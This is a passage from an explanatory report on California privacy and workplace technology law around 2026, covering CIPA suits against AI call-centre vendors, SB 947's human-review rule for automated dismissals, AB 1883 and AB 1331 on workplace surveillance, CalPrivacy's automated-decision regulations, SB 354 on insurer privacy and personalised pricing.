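The committee's staff concluded that ending private pen register claims would have little effect on people's ability to sue over secret surveillance, because other laws cover it. That is probably true when a tracker captures what someone reads or types, but it is less convincing for location data. In *Greenley*, the broker allegedly collected people's locations in secret and sold them, which is much more intrusive than an ordinary website logging IP addresses. The court let the pen register claim proceed but noted that courts do not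 treat a person's location as the "contents" of a communication, so § 631 is little help. Someone in the same position in 2027 could still sue under other privacy laws, but those often require proof of harm or of a serious intrusion.

### Claims over the contents of a communication

The distinction between contents and other data now matters more because it largely decides whether a visitor can sue under CIPA. Under § 631, search terms and activity in an app can count as contents, but contact details do not. A web address may or may not count. In a case about hospital websites, a judge treated addresses containing words such as "colitis" as contents because they revealed what patients were reading about.

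Plaintiffs also have to show that someone read the contents of a communication, or tried to, while it was in transit. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2025 for Eating Recovery Center, a treatment provider whose website used Meta's pixel, because the evidence showed that Meta had not done so. "The language of CIPA is a total mess," he wrote, and urged the legislature to start again. But in November 2026, a federal judge let a customer sue a laser hair removal chain for allegedly sharing her health information with Google, finding it plausible that someone had read her communications in transit, according to Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*.

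Section 632 is harder to use online. Courts presume that emails and chat messages are not confidential, because they leave a written record that the recipient can easily share. A company's promises can overcome the presumption. Flo, a period-tracking app, told users it would keep their health information private but sent some of it to Meta through Meta's software. A jury found that Meta had violated Section 632.

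Lawyers for businesses therefore expect lawsuits to change more than disappear. Goodwin predicts that the wave of cases will shrink and shift, and Sidley's *California’s SB 690 Clears the Legislature* (2026) also warns that the bill will not end CIPA lawsuits over tracking. Neither firm estimates how many cases the bill will eliminate. The committee's staff attributed most of the recent surge to pen register claims, while Sourcepoint says § 631 accounts for more filings.

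### AI chatbots and call tools

Sections 631 and 632 also apply when a company brings an AI vendor into a conversation with a customer. A company cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, so a shop that builds and runs its own chatbot is a party to the chat. But most shops buy the technology from a vendor. If the vendor's software receives the customer's words, a court has to decide whether the vendor is the shop's tool or an uninvited third party.

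Courts have used two tests to decide whether the vendor is a third party. Under the "extension" test, the vendor counts as the shop's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. A federal court applied this test in *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a case about software that recorded visitors' activity on a weight-loss company's website. Under the "capability" test, the vendor is a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does.

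Training is the most obvious such purpose for an AI company, and the choice of test matters most when the vendor could train on conversations but does not:

| What the vendor does | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own models on customers' calls | Third party | Third party |
| Could train on the calls but does not | The shop's tool | Third party |
| Has no ability to use the calls for itself | The shop's tool | The shop's tool |

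The leading case is *Ambriz v. Google*, decided in February 2025. The plaintiffs had called several companies' customer service lines, which used a Google AI product for call centres. They said they had not agreed to let Google listen. Google replied that it only supplied a tool to those companies and did not train its AI model on the calls (Goodwin, 2025).

The court used the capability test and refused to dismiss the case. It treated Google as a third party because Google could benefit from the data, "regardless of whether or not it actually did so", according to a passage quoted in National Law Review. At that stage, the plaintiffs' allegation that Google could use the calls to improve its products was enough.

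Judge Susan Illston took the same approach that August in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). The plaintiff had phoned Domino's to order a pizza and reached ConverseNow's AI voice assistant. Illston rejected ConverseNow's argument that it was an extension of Domino's and let the claims under § 631 and § 632 continue. Both rulings came before any trial, so neither court found that the AI company had broken the law.

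One argument for the capability test rests on the wording of § 631, which bans learning the contents of a communication and separately bans using what was learned. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a federal judge reasoned that requiring proof of use for the first offence would make the second largely redundant. Another argument is that callers cannot check what a vendor does with a recording.

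The objection is that almost any cloud company could technically exploit the data it processes, so the test could make a vendor liable for something it has promised not to do and has never done. A vendor can reduce the risk by making its own use of the data technically impossible, but a promise in a contract may not be enough if a court looks only at capability.

*The Collapse of Capability Theory*, a law journal article, reports that plaintiffs' firms filed more than a dozen similar cases after *Ambriz*. It argues that *Popa v. Microsoft*, a 2025 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states, could defeat many of them. In *Popa*, a woman sued over Microsoft software that recorded how she used a pet supply website. The court held that she had not suffered the kind of concrete harm that federal courts require. A plaintiff who says only that a vendor *could* misuse her call may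 have the same problem.

*Popa* is a weaker obstacle to lawsuits over voice recordings than it looks. Recording someone's voice as she gives a company her personal details is closer to traditional eavesdropping than logging her clicks on a shop's website. The federal rule also does not bind state courts, where she could bring the same claim.

Businesses can avoid most of this uncertainty by getting consent. The usual message that a call "may be recorded" might not be enough, because plaintiffs often complain that they weren't told an AI vendor was involved or could use the call to improve its own models, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. A clearer message would name the vendor and explain what it does with the recording. Written chats are somewhat safer under § 632 because they are presumed not to be confidential, but that presumption does not apply to § 631. AI tools that record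 meetings raise the same consent issue, and Rijo notes that plaintiffs have already sued over them under § 632.

The legislature may return to these sections in 2027. When Newsom signed SB 690, he urged lawmakers to keep working on limits to other website tracking claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*. In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) think he meant § 631. If lawmakers extended SB 690's wording to that section, people could no longer bring § 631 claims over chatbots on private companies' websites. *Ambriz* and *ConverseNow* would probably survive because both are about telephone calls.

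## SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331: automated decisions and monitoring at work

Newsom signed three laws on how employers use technology to judge and monitor their staff on the same day as SB 690. SB 947 requires a human check before an employer dismisses or disciplines someone mainly because of an automated score or recommendation. AB 1883 bans AI tools that read employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 restricts surveillance in workplace bathrooms. All three are part of the Labor Code and have no size threshold, so they apply to small firms, nonprofits and public bodies that the CCPA does not cover.

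### The tools and workers SB 947 covers

SB 947, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act", regulates automated decision systems (ADS). The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines an ADS as a computational process that is derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and produces simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must assist or replace a person's discretionary decisions and materially affect people.

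An automated decision system (ADS) does not have to involve AI. A program that counts late arrivals and ranks employees by reliability probably qualifies, because it uses data analytics to produce a score. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access tools, calculators and databases, so a time clock that only stores arrival times is probably not an ADS.

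SB 947 protects employees but not independent contractors. Earlier versions referred to "workers" and covered "deactivation" (when an app stops offering jobs to a driver or courier). CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that lawmakers later replaced "worker" with "employee" in the main provisions and removed deactivation from the list of regulated decisions. Most ride-hailing drivers in California are independent contractors under Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, so the law will rarely help them.

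Unions and employers can opt out of SB 947 through a collective agreement, but only if the agreement explicitly waives the law, sets pay and working conditions, and protects employees from "algorithmic management", which the bill does not define. The bill also exempts systems that an employer needs to comply with federal laws or contracts on aircraft development, defence, national security or space.

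### Uses that SB 947 bans outright

Three bans apply to any use of an ADS, including scheduling and pay. An employer may not use one to:

- violate employment, workplace safety or civil rights law, or prevent compliance with it;
- infer an employee's protected status, such as religion, disability or sexual orientation;
- "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights".

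The first ban mostly covers conduct that was already illegal, but it adds a penalty. The second ban applies even if the employer never acts on the inference. For example, a company could not use software to guess from an employee's absences that she was pregnant.

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the third ban as unique and broadly worded. However, the word "and" limits it. An employer that predicts who will join a union and cuts those people's shifts violates the ban, but one that only makes the prediction might not. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), the bill as introduced prohibited systems that try to predict employees' future behaviour. Under the final version, an employer can predict who is likely to quit.

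### Sole and primary reliance: a warehouse example

SB 947's other main duties apply only to disciplinary and termination decisions. An employer may not rely "solely" on an ADS to make these decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The law does not define "solely" or "primarily."

Suppose a warehouse uses scheduling software that scores employees on attendance and speed. In August 2027, the software gives one employee 31 points out of 100 and recommends dismissing her, because she missed three shifts and works more slowly than her colleagues. The employer's duties depend on what her manager does next:

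| What the manager does | Reliance on the ADS | Result under SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the software send a dismissal letter | Sole | Prohibited |
| Clicks "approve" without checking anything | Probably sole | Prohibited |
| Confirms the absences and dismisses her mainly because of the recommendation | Primary | Allowed, with a notice |
| Checks the absences but cannot confirm them | Primary | The employer may not use the recommendation |
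| Dismisses her for a fight that two supervisors saw, and gives the score no real weight | Neither | No duty to corroborate or send a notice |
| Gives her fewer shifts because of the score | Unclear | Depends on whether the cut is disciplinary |

The manager who clicks "approve" adds nothing to the decision, so the employer has probably relied on the software alone. If a court called this primary reliance instead, the employer would still have broken the law by failing to corroborate the decision.

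The reviewer can corroborate the recommendation with the data behind the score or other relevant information. Examples in SB 947 include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. In the warehouse, the manager might find that the employee had swapped one of the three shifts with a colleague, and that the software had recorded the swap as an absence. The recommendation would then be inaccurate, and the employer could not use it to dismiss her. It could still dismiss her for other reasons, such as misconduct it had documented separately.

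The main weakness of this check is that the reviewer could rely only on the data that produced the score. If a faulty handheld scanner missed some of the employee's work, both the scanner's log and the score will make her look slow. SB 947 does not require the reviewer to have any training or to speak to the employee. But once a reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must stop using it for the decision.

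### The notice and the employee's data

If the manager corroborates the recommendation and dismisses the employee, the employer must give her a separate written notice when it tells her the decision. In the notice, the employer must explain in plain language that it relied primarily on an ADS, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that it may not retaliate against her for using her rights. It must also give her a human contact who can tell her more about the decision and her right to a description of her data.

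The notice does not have to include her score or explain how the software calculated it. If she asks, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The description might list the dates of her absences and the number of items she handled per hour. The law sets no deadline for responding. The employer must anonymise any information about customers or other employees.

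Earlier versions of SB 947 entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of their data. A copy would have been more useful for finding errors, because workers could have compared every recorded absence with their own calendars. SB 947 does not state how much detail an answer must include, though a vague one such as "attendance records from May to August" would hardly be meaningful.

Employees of large warehouses can also request 90 days of their own work-speed data under California's 2021 law on warehouse quotas if they believe a quota made them miss a break or violate safety rules. SB 947 lets employers skip duplicate notices about automated decisions under other state laws, but that exception does not apply to quotas. It also does not release businesses from CalPrivacy's regulations on automated decisionmaking, which also cover employment.

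### Enforcing SB 947

The Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labor standards division, can investigate complaints, issue citations and order temporary relief, and public prosecutors can sue. An employer owes $500 per violation, and courts can award punitive damages and attorney's fees. If the warehouse dismissed 40 employees without the required notices, it would owe $20,000, assuming each missing notice counts as one violation.

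The rule on proof may matter more than the fine. Once someone shows that the employer used an ADS in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This helps employees because they seldom know how much weight a manager gave to a score. Because of a drafting error, the rule applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" but omits termination. Lawmakers apparently missed one reference to deactivation when they removed the others. A court would probably apply the rule to dismissals anyway, since the same sentence later mentions termination.

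Lawmakers also removed a provision that let workers sue for damages. An employee may still be able to sue under the Private Attorneys General Act, a 2004 law that lets employees seek civil penalties under the Labor Code on the state's behalf, and SB 947 contains no exemption from it. The employee would get only a share of the penalties, not compensation for losing her job.

The law starts on July 1, 2027, so a dismissal in June 2027 would not require corroboration or a notice.

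### The 2025 veto and the case for a narrower law

Newsom vetoed McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, on October 13, 2025. The bill would have required employers to notify workers before using an automated decision system (ADS) and to keep an updated list of every ADS in use (California Legislature, *SB 7*, 2025). It would also have regulated the use of these systems in hiring, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

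In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's "overly broad restrictions" and "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (quoted in Cardman, 2025, *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws*). He wanted to see how the state's new AI regulations worked first.

SB 947 addresses the objection about notices. It drops SB 7's advance notice, list of systems and rules on hiring, so an employer that uses software only to assign shifts does not have to notify anyone. It keeps SB 7's ban on sole reliance and its notice after a dismissal, so in 2026 Newsom accepted two of the main duties he had rejected a year earlier.

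The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 947 with the Teamsters, argued that people should control the technology that employers use to manage them. It also said that polls showed support for such safeguards across the political spectrum. According to HR Dive, McNerney said that hundreds of "bossware" products were on the market and that some had caused errors such as accidental terminations.

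Employers had automated parts of the dismissal process before the current AI boom. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2019 that Amazon's tracking system could generate warnings and terminations over productivity without a supervisor's input. One Baltimore warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. SB 947 would require someone to check the decision, even if supervisors could already override it.

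The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents software companies, also opposed it. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), the California Farm Bureau objected to the bill's breadth, complaining that it regulated "low-risk applications" of automated systems.

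The definition of an ADS is broad and probably includes a simple reliability ranking. But the duties to corroborate and notify apply only when an employer uses the output to discipline or dismiss someone, which is not a low-risk use for that person. The opponents' objection about paperwork is stronger, because the rule on proof means that even an employer that gave a score little weight will want records to show it.

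In February, labor leaders from several states also warned Newsom that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*). He signed only some of the eight bills they wanted, including SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation substantially causes a mass layoff. SB 947 does not restrict such layoffs, because it regulates how employers decide to dismiss workers, not whether they may replace them with software.

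No other US state bans sole reliance on an ADS for these decisions, according to Tobey and colleagues. The European Union has had a similar rule since 2018. Its General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

### How well people check automated advice

SB 947 depends on reviewers noticing when an automated recommendation is wrong. Experiments in other fields suggest that they often do not.

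For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group classified only about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

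A similar problem appears in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from simulated AI that favoured certain racial groups. Participants with no AI help or an unbiased system chose the groups at equal rates, while those given biased recommendations followed them up to 90% of the time. The participants did not know the candidates, whereas a manager who has worked with an employee for years may have more reason to doubt a bad score.

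People do better when they have information that the system lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. Staff heard what callers said, which the software did not, and used its risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

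The hotline study suggests that an employer should give its reviewer evidence from outside the system. SB 947 permits but does not require this. In the warehouse, a manager who asks the employee about her absences is more likely to discover the shift swap than one who compares her score with the log it was based on.

Green is more sceptical of such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look legitimate. SB 947's notice carries that risk because an employee who reads that a human corroborated her dismissal may not challenge it, even if the review took a minute. SB 947 does not require employers to record how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations, though that figure could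 help investigators find reviewers who approve everything.

### AB 1883: emotions and neural data

AB 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional states, or to collect neural data. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) defines a surveillance tool as almost any technology that collects information about employees by means other than direct observation by a person.

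As in the CCPA, neural data means measurements of nervous-system activity, not anything inferred from other information. A headband that measures brain waves collects neural data, while a watch that measures heart rate probably does not. But the ban on reading emotions would apply if an employer used AI to predict from an employee's heart rate that he was anxious.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) defends the bill by arguing that people should not have to give up their privacy in exchange for a job. Accuracy is another reason for the ban. Barrett and colleagues' *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) reviews research on facial expressions and concludes that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile. People express the same emotion in different ways, and they also scowl when concentrating. An employer that disciplined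 staff for looking angry could therefore punish people who were not angry.

AB 1883 adds that it does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the two bans. Tobey and colleagues treat safety as an exception to both. The clause could instead be a reminder that ordinary safety cameras remain legal. Their reading fits the wording better, because only tools used for other purposes have to avoid reading emotions and collecting neural data. On that reading, the law would probably apply as follows:

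| Use of AI | Result under AB 1883 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software tells a call centre manager that an employee sounds irritated | Prohibited | It infers an employee's emotion |
| The same software analyses only the callers' moods | Allowed | The employer does not use it on employees |
| A camera warns a truck driver that his eyes are closing | Allowed | Tiredness is probably not an emotion, and the purpose is safety |
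| A headband reads a crane operator's brain activity to detect fatigue | Allowed | It collects neural data, but for safety |
| The employer uses the headband to rank operators by concentration | Prohibited | It collects neural data for another purpose |
| Software rates a job applicant's enthusiasm in a video interview | Not covered | An applicant is not yet an employee |

The safety exception in AB 1883 could become a large loophole. An employer might monitor everyone's voice for anger and argue that this helps prevent violence. The bill does not require the tool to be necessary or effective, or stop the employer from later using readings collected for safety in a performance review. The European Union's AI Act has a similar ban on inferring emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

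In May, AB 1883 was much broader. It also covered tools without AI, banned inferences from the way people walk, and restricted facial recognition, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1883* (2026). The final law still allows employers to track location, keystrokes and productivity, which is hard to reconcile with the California Farm Bureau's warning that the bill would "severely" restrain productivity monitoring.

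The Senate Appropriations Committee removed the private right of action from AB 1883, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, though the California Farm Bureau still reported in September that employees could sue under the bill. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce AB 1883, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. One remaining sentence mentions penalties that "an employee" may recover, which could encourage employees to try suing under the Private Attorneys General Act here too.

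### AB 1331: surveillance in workplace bathrooms

AB 1331, by Assemblymember Sade Elhawary, prohibits employers from using surveillance tools to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms, unless a court orders it. The ban covers tools with or without AI. California already prohibited audio and video recording of employees in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms, so the new law mainly adds protection against other tracking, such as location tracking through a handheld scanner.

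Employees can leave such devices outside when they enter a bathroom, unless the law requires them to remain available during a break. However, the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) has several exceptions:

- The employer does not violate the law if an employee voluntarily brings a device in.
- The employer can require a badge or personal alarm for identification, safety or access to a locked bathroom, if the device records no audio or video and contains no AI.
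- The employer can check a device for the "one-time entry and exit" of a bathroom.

The first exception could matter most for work phones, because many people carry a phone everywhere without thinking about it, and an employer could argue that they chose to bring it. The third exception lets an employer see when someone went in and came out, though the words "one-time" leave it unclear whether the employer can add up those visits over a month. The 2025 version would have prohibited collecting data on how often workers used the bathroom.

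That version also covered locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. The enacted law covers only bathrooms. The older restrictions on recording still apply in locker rooms and changing rooms, but AB 1331 does not stop an employer from monitoring conversations in a breakroom. California's wiretap law might prohibit that monitoring if the conversations are confidential.

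AB 1331 has the same maximum penalty and public enforcers as AB 1883, and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before SB 947.

Governor Newsom issued signing messages with both surveillance laws. Governors use such messages to direct state agencies or ask for follow-up legislation, but the messages are not binding (Micheli, *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages*, 2025). Newsom's successor will have to decide on any follow-up bills because Newsom's term ends in January (California Employment Law Report, *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk*, 2026).

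## Automated decisions about consumers: state regulations, SB 354 on insurance and AB 2564 on prices

Most of California's rules on automated decisions about consumers come from CalPrivacy's regulations, not from the 2026 bills. The regulations on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) cover lending, housing, education, work and health care, but not insurance or the prices shops charge. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. SB 354, which Newsom signed, gives insurance customers new rights over their data from July 2028. AB 2564, which would have restricted prices based on personal data, failed on the last night of the session.

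### Which decisions the regulations cover

The state regulations define automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or "substantially replace", human decisionmaking (CalPrivacy, 2026). Technology substantially replaces human decisionmaking when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

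The rules on notice, opting out and explanations apply only to a "significant decision", which provides or denies someone:

- financial services, such as a loan, a bank account or an instalment plan;
- housing;
- education, including admission, a diploma or expulsion;
- work, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal;
- health care.

For example, a large landlord might use its own software to score rental applicants. The table compares the landlord's decisions with some made by other companies.

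| Decision | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects an applicant and nobody looks at her file | Yes | It denies housing without human involvement |
| An employee accepts every score without reading the applications | Yes | The employee does not analyse anything |
| An employee weighs the score against the application and can overrule it | No | A human is involved |
| The software rejects her because the apartment is already let | No | Decisions based only on vacancy are exempt |
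| A shop's software chooses which advertisement she sees | No | Advertising is exempt |
| An insurer's software refuses to insure her belongings | No | Insurance is not on the list |

The regulations cover fewer lending and health care decisions than they appear to, because the CCPA exempts much of the data used in them. Federal law already governs most of what a bank knows about its borrowers, and medical privacy laws govern most patient records. A landlord that uses a tenant-screening company's report may also be partly exempt, because federal credit reporting law covers those reports.

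### Notice, opting out and explanations

The landlord must notify the applicant by the time it collects the information its software will use. If it later decides to use information it already has in this way, it must notify her before the software processes it. The notice must explain the specific decision, which kinds of information affect the output, how the landlord uses that output, and what happens instead if she opts out. A landlord that wrote only that it uses ADMT "to make a significant decision" would break the rule.

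She can then tell the landlord not to use ADMT on her. A business must offer at least two ways of opting out, such as an online form and a phone number, according to National Law Review. It does not have to offer an opt-out at all in three situations:

- It lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.
- It uses ADMT only to judge whether an applicant can do a job or a course, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.
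- It uses ADMT only to assign work or set pay, under the same conditions.

Many companies will probably use the appeal exception instead of offering an opt-out. The exception is available for every kind of significant decision, and it lets a business keep automating the initial decisions and review only those that people contest. This is worse for applicants than an opt-out because, for example, a landlord may have let the apartment to someone else by the time a rejected applicant wins her appeal.

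After the decision, she can ask the landlord to explain the logic of the system and how the landlord used its output in her case. If the landlord plans to use the same output for another significant decision about her, the explanation must cover that too, as National Law Review notes. The landlord might answer that the software compared her income with the rent, counted her recent job changes, and rejects anyone with fewer than 60 points. The landlord can leave out trade secrets and some information about security and fraud prevention.

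### When a business must assess the risks

The regulations also require a business to weigh privacy risks against benefits before it starts certain activities, even if it makes no automated decisions. These activities include selling or sharing personal information, processing sensitive data outside employment and using ADMT for major decisions, according to a summary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles. They also include using software to draw certain conclusions about employees or students from systematic observation, or about anyone from their presence at a clinic, food pantry, union office or similar place.

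A business must also do an assessment if it intends to use personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train technology that identifies or profiles people by their physical characteristics, such as facial or emotion recognition. In one of CalPrivacy's examples, a company must do an assessment because it plans to extract faceprints from consumers' photographs to train facial recognition.

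Training an ordinary chatbot on personal information does not by itself require a company to do a risk assessment. The company may need one if its users' conversations reveal sensitive information, such as their illnesses. Whether those users have a right to have their data removed from the model depends on the CCPA's deletion rules, not on the assessment.

In its report, the business must state a specific purpose ("to improve our services" is too vague), the minimum data it needs, how long it will keep the data, roughly how many people are affected and its planned safeguards. It must also identify possible harms. CalPrivacy's examples include discrimination and higher prices based on profiling. A company that supplies other businesses with ADMT trained on personal information must give them the facts they need for their own assessments.

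The stated goal of the risk assessments is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, but the business itself decides whether they do. It files only a summary with CalPrivacy, including the number of assessments, the kinds of data involved and an executive's declaration under penalty of perjury. CalPrivacy or the Attorney General can demand the full reports, which the business must provide within 30 days. A business that has reached a self-serving conclusion is therefore unlikely to face questions unless one of them requests the reports.

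The duty to do assessments began on January 1, 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The deadlines depend on when the activity starts:

| Activity | Assessment due | Summary due |
|---|---|---|
| Began before 2026 and continues | December 31, 2027 | April 1, 2028 |
| Begins in 2026 or 2027 | Before it begins | April 1, 2028 |
| Begins in 2028 | Before it begins, if the business does the assessment that year | April 1, 2029 |

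The business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a change that makes the risks materially worse.

### How CalPrivacy narrowed the regulations

CalPrivacy proposed these regulations in November 2024 and published a much narrower version in May 2025, which its board adopted that July. CalPrivacy's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the changes.

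The most important change was to drop technology that only "substantially facilitates" a human decision. Under the draft, a landlord could not necessarily have avoided the rules by having an employee consider an applicant's score. CalPrivacy also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, and dropped rules on profiling people for behavioural advertising and on training generative AI. It also dropped a duty to notify people of adverse decisions, so a rejected applicant who wants an explanation now has to remember the earlier notice and ask for one.

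One change instead broadened consumers' right to opt out. The draft would have let businesses refuse opt-outs from systems used for security, fraud prevention or safety, but the final version dropped that exception.

Business groups had pushed for a narrower scope. The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) wanted the opt-out to cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. It also argued that the draft exceeded CalPrivacy's legal authority and encroached on the work of the legislature and governor. Other commenters feared that the definition of ADMT could include spreadsheets and calculators, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, and Newsom urged the agency not to stifle the AI industry.

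The complaint about spreadsheets was overstated, because the draft already excluded them unless a business used them to replace or substantially facilitate a human decision. CalPrivacy dropped insurance for a different reason, saying that covering fewer kinds of decisions would make the rules simpler for businesses to implement. It also said that the narrower definitions were closer to those in Europe and Colorado, and that it might revisit them.

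### SB 354: new privacy rules for insurers

Newsom signed SB 354 on September 27, 2026. CalMatters' *SB 354* (2026) shows that the Secretary of State filed it that day as Chapter 481. The Assembly had passed it 59–16 and the Senate had accepted the final version 30–10, according to LegiScan's *Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Act*.

SB 354, by Senator Monique Limón and sponsored by Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara, rewrites an insurance privacy law from about 1980. Proposition 24 required CalPrivacy to apply the CCPA to insurers only where it protects people better than the Insurance Code. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 354* (2026), describes the result as a patchwork in which two regulators share the work. The bill is meant to make the insurance law stricter than the CCPA throughout, so that the Insurance Commissioner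 alone is responsible.

From July 1, 2028, the main duties and penalties will be:

| Subject | Rule under SB 354 |
|---|---|
| Notice | Customers get a privacy notice as a separate document, and current customers also get a notice of their rights |
| Consent | A company may share personal information only as needed for an insurance transaction, or for another purpose that it has fully disclosed and the customer has agreed to |
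| Retention | Insurers need a written policy and schedule for keeping records |
| Service providers | A contract must govern what a provider does with customers' information |
| Refusals | An insurer must give the customer specified information about an adverse underwriting decision, such as a refusal of cover |
| Penalties | At least $5,000, up to a total of $1 million for multiple violations |

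An insurer that ignores an order to stop faces a fine of at least $15,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the violations are a general business practice.

The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July had more detailed rules on consent. It required insurers to get a customer's agreement before sharing her information for outside marketing or research, but let them use it to market their own or a partner's financial products until she objected. It also banned the sale of personal information. That ban does not appear in the official summary of the enacted law, although the law's limits on sharing would prevent many sales.

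The July version had no exemption for small businesses, so it would have covered a one-person insurance agency that is too small for the CCPA.

Oakland Privacy, which supported SB 354, was concerned about how much data insurers collect. It said the insurer Lemonade gathers 1,500 data points per customer, and that General Motors had passed drivers' data to the data company LexisNexis, with bad consequences for the drivers' insurance. SB 354 may do little to prevent cases like the General Motors one, because an insurer can argue that driving data is reasonably necessary to judge a driver's risk.

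Insurance associations objected that an earlier version of SB 354 treated an insurer's own processing of data like sharing it with outsiders, and would have required consent more often than European law does. They proposed amendments to make the bill, in their view, workable, and argued that a national model due from state insurance regulators in 2027 would make the rules more uniform. On June 26, lawmakers responded to part of this criticism by separating the rules on processing from those on sharing.

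### Refused insurance because of an automated score

Suppose an insurer uses software to score houses by their likely repair costs. In August 2028, the insurer refuses to insure a woman's house because outdated county records show a 30-year-old roof. She replaced that roof in 2024.

An insurer might refuse a consumer because of a mistake in a public record. According to the Assembly committee, the insurance law already requires the insurer to explain the refusal and identify the specific information behind it. That duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. SB 354 keeps a disclosure duty for refusals and sets out how the consumer can see, correct or delete the information the insurer holds. The July version extended those rights to publicly available information, which would matter in this case. The CCPA would not help the consumer correct the mistake because it excludes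 public records.

She has no right to have a person review the refusal. The July version also did not let customers opt out of processing that is reasonably necessary for an insurance transaction, and an insurer would surely count scoring as necessary. She can learn that the age of the roof counted against her, but the disclosure rules do not clearly entitle her to know how the software weighed it. Even if the insurer corrects the record, it can still refuse to insure her for another lawful reason.

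A consumer may be able to sue if an insurer ignores their request. The older law lets people sue over access, correction, deletion and notices of adverse decisions. The July version of SB 354 would have extended that right to violations of the rules on consent, sales and retention. The insurance associations opposed this extension.

### How personalised pricing works

AB 2564, by Assemblymember Chris Ward, was about "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses information about a shopper to estimate what she will pay and sets her price accordingly. The information can include her location, type of phone and browsing history, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2564* (2026). Retailers prefer the term "personalised pricing".

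Suppose an online shop buys baby thermometers for $20 each and has 100 interested shoppers. Thirty are new parents searching late at night, who would pay up to $50. The other 70 would pay up to $30. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it earns more at $30, where it makes $1,000 from 100 sales, than at $50, where it makes $900 from 30 sales. If its software can recognise the new parents from their browsing, it can charge them $50 and everyone else $30.

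| Shoppers | Profit at $30 for all | Profit at $50 for all | Profit with personalised prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 would pay $50, 70 would pay $30 | $1,000 | $900 | $1,600 |
| 50 would pay $50, 50 would pay $30 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |

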